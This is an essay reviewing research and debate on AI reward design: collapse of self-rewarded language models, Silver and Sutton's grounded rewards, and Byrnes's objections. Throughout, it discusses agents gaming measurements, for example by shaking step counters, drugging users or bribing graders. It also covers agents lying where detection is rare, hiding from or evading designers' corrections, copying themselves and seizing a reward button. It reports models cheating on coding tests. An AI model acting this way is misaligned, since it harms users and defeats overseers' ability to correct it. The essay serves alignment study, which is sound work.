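*Co-rewarding* (2025) rewarded a model when its answers to two wordings of the same question matched. The accuracy of its majority answers stayed about the same throughout training, whereas with ordinary majority voting it dropped sharply. Rewording makes some accidental agreement less likely, but a model that answered 0 to every question would still be rewarded.

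Training can also reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong such a reward has to be. In one version of their model, with ten possible answers, the necessary strength is 0.10 when all ten are equally likely and rises to 0.28 once one answer has half the probability. A weaker reward is therefore enough to prevent collapse early on. In an experiment with mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 answers was right, but it made a single answer less likely to be right. They also proved that exploration which treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority, because it doesn't change which answer is ahead.

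He and colleagues had more success when the model checked its own work on a task where checking is easy. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge whether its calculation was correct. Around step 200 it began to exploit its own judgements and their accuracy fell, but the accuracy then recovered and the model kept improving at the task. A version already trained to follow instructions went from just over 60% correct to over 80%. He and colleagues class this as an external reward, which seems generous, since the same model did the checking. The checker could at least use arithmetic rather than rely only on its own confidence, but one simple task is weak evidence that this would work more widely.

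### How often, and by what, must the signal be corrected?

In a rat, a learned reward gradually fades when food stops following it. A language model's reward for agreement among its answers has no equivalent of missing food to weaken it, and it is highest when it has lost all connection with correct answers. Once the model answers 0 all 32 times, each answer earns a reward of 1, which is also the group average, so the rewards don't push the model to change. Without outside correction, it can keep answering 0 indefinitely.

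A learned signal can sustain behaviour without any support from the reward it replaced. This counts against the simple form of the claim that learned signals need upkeep to sustain behaviour, although they do need it to remain useful.

No fixed number of training steps is safe for every model, so checking every 500 steps might be too late for one and more often than another needs. He and colleagues trained seven models with settings that speed up collapse, and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate. The worst model took 14 steps and the best took 195. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on correct answers, so how long a model lasts depends partly on how much it already knows. Gao's results suggest that the amount of change in the model's behaviour is a better guide than training time.

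A small check can be enough to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems with known answers, and used them only for this decision, not to reward the model. Stopping training this way kept nearly all of the model's best performance on the other tests. It preserves the gains already made but doesn't let training continue.

A correction must affect the reward to keep training going, but it can be quite unreliable. Wilson's team calculated that if a fraction ε of correct rewards is reversed at random, the average push towards correct answers shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its full strength. With 30% reversed, 40% of the push remains, still in the right direction. A correction with far fewer mistakes could do more harm if they all favoured the same kind of answer. Asking a collapsed model to vote again is therefore useless, because every vote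 contains the same mistake.

Shafayat and colleagues leave training on a mixture of checked and unchecked problems to future research. Researchers could base rewards on the correct answer for 1%, 5% or 20% of problems and on the majority vote for the rest, to find the smallest share of checked problems that prevents collapse. This would be the nearest equivalent to Zimmerman's rats, which got water after only one buzz in ten. The checked problems would have to look just like the others, or the model might learn to solve only the checked ones and answer 0 to the rest.

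## What should the reward of a capable AI agent be anchored to?

Many of the jobs that people want AI agents to do, unlike mathematics problems, have no correct answer that can show when a reward is wrong. The designers of an agent that spends a year improving someone's health, for example, need another way to correct its reward. They could use people's judgements of the agent's actions, measurements of what those actions achieve, or values written directly into the agent. The choice matters more for a capable agent, because it can find ways of earning reward that its designers never thought of.

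### Rewards measured in the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that reward should be anchored to measurements rather than to an expert's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its results. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste. If the expert wrongly rejects a better recipe, an agent that gets its reward from that expert can't learn it.

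Silver and Sutton's "grounded rewards" come from the consequences of an agent's actions. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether they liked it. "Grounded" is broader here than in the dispute about brains, where O'Reilly wanted to tie value to survival. Silver and Sutton accept almost any measurable consequence, including profit and "likes".

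"Welcome to the Era of Experience" cites the success of AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. But a proof checker is about as reliable as a reward can be, so AlphaProof's success is weak evidence of how well an agent would learn from a reward based on heart rate.

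Silver and Sutton also want users to be able to choose an agent's goal, which a single fixed measurement wouldn't allow. They suggest that a neural network could combine measurements into a reward that suits the user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might use

reward = w₁ × steps + w₂ × hours of sleep

The agent would learn from this reward all day, and the user's occasional reports of satisfaction would adjust the weights w₁ and w₂. For instance, if the user complained of exhaustion, the network could lower w₁. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a lot of independent learning.

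Silver and Sutton think this would also make agents safer, because people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. An agent making paperclips would change course when people showed concern, long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment between the agent's goals and what people want, and that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

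### Why a measured signal can be the wrong one

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in roughly this way, but argues that the resulting agent would be indifferent to people. A step counter measures its own movement, so the agent could earn reward by attaching it to a paint shaker. The agent could also use drugs to increase the user's sleep, or bribe whoever marks the user's Spanish exam.

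Adjusting the weights doesn't help if the agent can cheat on every measurement. Suppose honest coaching produces 8,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep a day, while the paint shaker and the drugs produce 100,000 steps and 14 hours. Counting steps in thousands, the two rewards are

honest coaching: 8w₁ + 7w₂

cheating: 100w₁ + 14w₂

Cheating earns more reward whatever positive weights are used. Byrnes makes the same point about a system that chooses among combinations of 100 measurements. If every combination rewards something dangerous, choosing more cleverly among them doesn't help.

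A user would probably notice the paint shaker and complain, and the network could learn to distrust such high step counts. Byrnes accepts that this kind of correction works today. Developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. He expects the method to fail when agents can plan well enough to anticipate the correction. An agent that expects its designers to interfere with its plans could prepare for it, as a person packs a lunch when the cafeteria may be closed. It could hide what it is doing, copy itself to another computer, or force or manipulate users into reporting that they are satisfied.

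The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will still be able to correct the reward once an agent has a reason to stop them. Silver and Sutton don't explain why a capable agent would leave the correction process alone, which is a serious gap in their plan. Byrnes's prediction is also uncertain, since it concerns a kind of agent that nobody has built.

His claim about indifference rests on the difference between knowing what people want and caring about it. Seeing Ahmed queue for ice cream teaches an observer how to get ice cream, but it doesn't make the observer want any. An agent could likewise learn exactly what distresses people and treat it only as useful information. It also wouldn't necessarily learn to care just because cooperation usually brought it more reward. If cooperating is the better strategy in 95% of situations, a capable agent can cooperate in those and cheat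 in the other 5%.

Today's chatbots are a partial exception, as Byrnes acknowledges. They first learn to predict human text, which makes them imitate people without needing a reward for it. Their apparent kindness is some evidence about chatbots, but he thinks it is weak evidence about agents that learn almost everything from reward. His warning applies less strongly if future agents still get much of their behaviour from human text.

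*Foom & Doom 2* adds that programmers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language, so they can't simply tell the agent what they mean. Developers can partly avoid this problem by having a language model score behaviour against written rules. The agent might then exploit the scorer's mistakes, as models did in Gao's experiments.

### The reward function and the values it trains

Byrnes's argument depends on separating the reward function from the values an agent learns. The reward function scores what has already happened, while the critic evaluates plans beforehand, so their evaluations can differ. For example, many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug even though it would be very rewarding. Suppose a person's critic assigns the idea of taking the drug a value of −0.5, and each dose would produce a reward of 1. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the first dose would raise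 the value to −0.35, and the fourth would take it just above zero. But the person never takes the first dose because the value is negative, so it stays at −0.5.

People sometimes go further and change the reward itself. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, so that drinking is as unattractive in practice as it seems when he is planning his life. This is sensible for him, but a similar ability in an AI agent would worry its designer. The agent might avoid experiences that would change its values, or rewrite its reward function to match its current values.

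Byrnes therefore distinguishes two kinds of failure. In specification gaming, the reward function rewards the wrong behaviour. The standard example is a program that played a boat-racing game by spinning in circles, because this earned points without finishing the race. In goal misgeneralisation, the critic gives a high value to a plan that the reward function would penalise. Normally the penalty corrects the critic for next time, but if the plan was for the agent to copy itself onto the internet, the correction comes too late to stop it.

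*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. Yet a tiny change to the reward can completely alter what an agent learns. For example, swapping the rewards for winning and losing a board game trains the agent to become an expert at losing.

Punishing lies is harder than it sounds, because a reward function can punish only the lies that someone detects. Suppose a lie gains the agent 1 and costs it 10 if detected, which happens with probability p. The average reward for lying is then

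1 − 10p

Suppose a lie earns a reward of 1, minus a penalty of 10 if people detect it. The agent learns to be honest about subjects where people detect 30% of lies, because lying earns −2 on average, but it learns to lie where they detect only 5%, because lying then earns 0.5. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the break-even detection rate from 10% to 1%, but lies that nobody can detect still earn reward.

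Some findings from other research on reward design support Byrnes's complaint. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* reports that experts typically design reward functions by informal trial and error.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on a different approach, in which the system treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what its designer wants. A fitness agent might infer that its designer meant to reward walking, and so distrust steps from a paint shaker. This approach partly answers Byrnes's objection that knowing what people want doesn't make an agent want it too, because the agent would pursue the goal it inferred. But it could still infer the wrong goal, and someone would have to write the inference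 code.

Byrnes hopes to learn from human compassion. In *Reward Function Design*, he imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a small bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because merely thinking about the aliens' suffering feels bad. Byrnes calls reward functions "behaviorist" if they depend only on visible behaviour or the state of the world, and he thinks such functions can't produce this kind of restraint.

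Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to recognise people with the help of inborn responses to faces, voices and touch. The thought of a person, or even an alien, can then trigger this learned recognition. He argues that the brain updates the recognition system only when people are present. If it also updated when they were absent, people might gradually learn that hurting absent friends brought no immediate punishment, and stop caring about them.

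On this account, compassion is anchored to real contact but doesn't fade between meetings. But the account is only a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes admits that he doesn't know how to turn it into a reward function for AI. An agent that felt bad when it thought about suffering might also learn to avoid the thought rather than the harm, as people do when they prefer not to know how farms treat animals.

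### Reading and editing the critic

Herd puts more hope in the critic. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, he imagines prompting an agent to think about human flourishing, then raising the value its critic gives to whatever is active in its mind. The critic would also show, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the agent would pursue its current thought. Designers could then see and change the agent's goals without guessing what it had learned from its rewards.

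Designers would still need to know that the agent's idea of human flourishing matched theirs. Herd also worries that an agent's values could shift after people lost control of it, and the temporal-difference rule gives a reason to expect this. If designers raised the value of human flourishing to 1 but nothing in the agent's reward function supported it, experience would gradually undo the edit, just as a light loses its value when food stops following it. To make the edit last, designers would have to stop that part of the critic from learning or keep rewarding the agent for helping people.

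In the discussion below Herd's post, a commenter who opposed the proposal used the example of heroin to argue that values aren't all stored in one place. Heroin would excite the reward system of anyone who tried it, but most people don't want it. He argued that this preference is stored in the actor, the part that chooses what to do, as a result of the person's whole history. If so, reading only the critic, the part that estimates value, would be a misleading way to predict what an agent would do.

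Herd replied that both parts probably store the information. When someone thinks ahead to withdrawal and poverty, the critic gives those outcomes a very low value, which can outweigh the drug's appeal. But if the person never thinks of them, the critic may evaluate only the expected pleasure. Herd also conceded that habits can run without the critic. A designer who edited only the critic might therefore change an agent's considered plans but not its habits.

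The same commenter pointed out that a critic may start by rewarding small steps that only guide learning. A designer who read the critic early could mistake these steps for the agent's lasting goals. Herd agreed that the critic comes to represent adult values only after a lot of learning. He thought the crucial question was whether designers could still reprogram the critic once the agent knew enough to understand what they wanted.

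### Does a trained agent want reward?

An agent that cared mainly about its reward signal would defeat any of these designs by wireheading. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't assume an agent will care mainly about reward. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, and these need not include a desire for reward. Turner compared this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but didn't produce people who try to have as many descendants as possible.

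A critic of the post replied that humans are weak evidence, because much more than reward learning shapes what people want. He also argued that training could favour reward-seeking whenever the reward differs slightly but consistently from the task. If raters like flattering answers a little too much, a model that predicts what they like will keep scoring higher than one that just tries to be helpful.

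Byrnes defended a more cautious claim, that a trained agent won't necessarily seek reward. If finishing a task has always brought reward, an agent might come to want finished tasks, reward or both. Training might also favour a simpler motive that earns slightly less reward. An agent that wanted finished tasks might avoid situations where it could get reward without finishing the task, as people avoid addictive drugs. Participants in later discussions replied that an agent would seek reward if it planned by estimating its total future reward and its estimates were accurate.

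A high score doesn't show that an agent wants reward. Suppose an agent wants raspberries but gets more reward for picking blueberries. If each blueberry would make it want blueberries more, it has a reason to avoid them. But if training preserves whichever overall strategy scores best, the agent has a reason to pick blueberries so that it keeps wanting raspberries.

Byrnes illustrates his view with an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button. The agent will probably come to want the button pressed, and may try to take control of it. It won't necessarily want to break open the wall and connect the wires behind the button, even if it understands them perfectly. If it did this once, it would learn to want to do it again, but whether it tries the first time depends on its current critic.

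The person discussing this with Byrnes thought such an arrangement would be fragile. A very simple agent might be satisfied with videos of the button, a cleverer one would want the real button, and a still cleverer one might turn to the wire. Byrnes answered that videos would soon lose their appeal because no reward followed them, and that understanding the wire wouldn't necessarily make an agent want it, just as understanding how a drug works doesn't make anyone addicted. This makes wireheading less certain, but an agent that seizes the button is dangerous whether or not it uses the wire.

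### The mathematician and the pill

The same person asked Byrnes why, if reward shaped a mathematician's desires, she would probably refuse a drug that only made her feel she had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture.

Byrnes answered that proving the hypothesis isn't a primary reward. He guessed that she wants the proof because it would satisfy her curiosity and win her admiration, and he gave different answers for four offers:

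- A pill that would bring her a different important discovery, with real admiration for it, would appeal to her.
- A pill that only gave her a false memory of the proof would not, because she can see in advance that it offers neither understanding nor admiration.
- A pill that produced the same pleasure without either of them would be like cocaine, and she would refuse it for the same reason that people refuse cocaine.
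- If someone secretly told her the proof and let her take the credit, she might accept. Many people would refuse, because admiration feels less good to someone who knows she hasn't earned it.

His answer explains how a learned value can protect a person from wireheading, because she judges the pill by her current values, not by how she would feel after taking it. But the four predictions come from intuition. A mathematician who has worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 20 years might refuse to swap its proof for another discovery, which would suggest that the proof had become an end in itself for her. Ainslie's theory could also explain why she refuses the false memory, since accepting it would be like cheating at solitaire.

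The other person concluded instead that people care about the real world because evolution made them that way. He thought an agent that learned only from its own rewards would tend to wirehead, and that designers should make it care about the world in some other way, such as through imitation. Byrnes replied that evolution often works through reward. Falling from a cliff can kill a person before they learn anything, but an inborn fear of heights is a punishment that comes early enough to teach them to keep away from the edge.

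### Gaming the anchor or drifting from it

Byrnes describes the designer's choice as one between too much and too little learning from reward. As an agent keeps learning, its values fit the reward function more closely, including the function's mistakes. The simplest remedy is to stop the agent's values from changing after a certain time, but then they depend heavily on its early experience and may not extend sensibly to new situations. Byrnes thinks stopping all such learning at once is too crude, and is more interested in stopping particular kinds of learning in particular situations, as he believes the brain does with compassion.

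Models tested in 2025 and 2026 show both problems. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by getting code to pass its tests without solving the problem. Their anchor was a real measurement, and they gamed it. The language models that learned to answer 0 to almost every question were rewarded for agreement with no outside anchor, and that reward drifted away from the truth.

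Cheating on a test doesn't show whether a model is pursuing reward or has just learned a habit that used to earn it. In a 2025 discussion, Byrnes called o3's dishonesty a minor problem that companies could soon correct, because they could penalise blatant cheating just as they penalise wrong answers. In 2026 models were still pursuing scores at the expense of tasks, so the problem has lasted longer than he expected. Another participant hoped that developers would have to solve it anyway to build very capable agents. Developers have a commercial reason to stop cheating that customers notice, but much less reason to look for the rest.

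A comment on *Reward Function Design* proposes making agents so averse to risk that seizing control isn't worth the gamble. The agent would value an amount of resources w at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

where a sets how cautious it is. If a is 1, a certain payment of 1 is worth 0.63. However much the agent could seize, the value can't exceed 1, so a takeover with a 60% chance of success is worth at most 0.60 if failure leaves it with nothing. The agent should therefore accept the payment. A payment of 5 is worth 0.993, which would make even a 99% chance of success unattractive. The arithmetic works, but only if training makes the agent value resources in this way. An agent that had learned to want something else might still take the gamble.

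Value drift, if someone notices it, is easier to repair than an agent's control of its own reward, because an agent whose values have drifted may still respond to new rewards. Once an agent controls the source of its reward, its designers can no longer give it new ones. Researchers could compare the two risks in a simulation by training fitness agents with rewards from a step counter that the agents can shake. They could freeze some agents' values early in training, freeze others' later and let the rest keep learning, and then measure how fit the simulated users became. If the agents that kept learning started shaking the counter and those frozen early gave poor advice to new users, the best time to freeze an agent's values would be somewhere in between.
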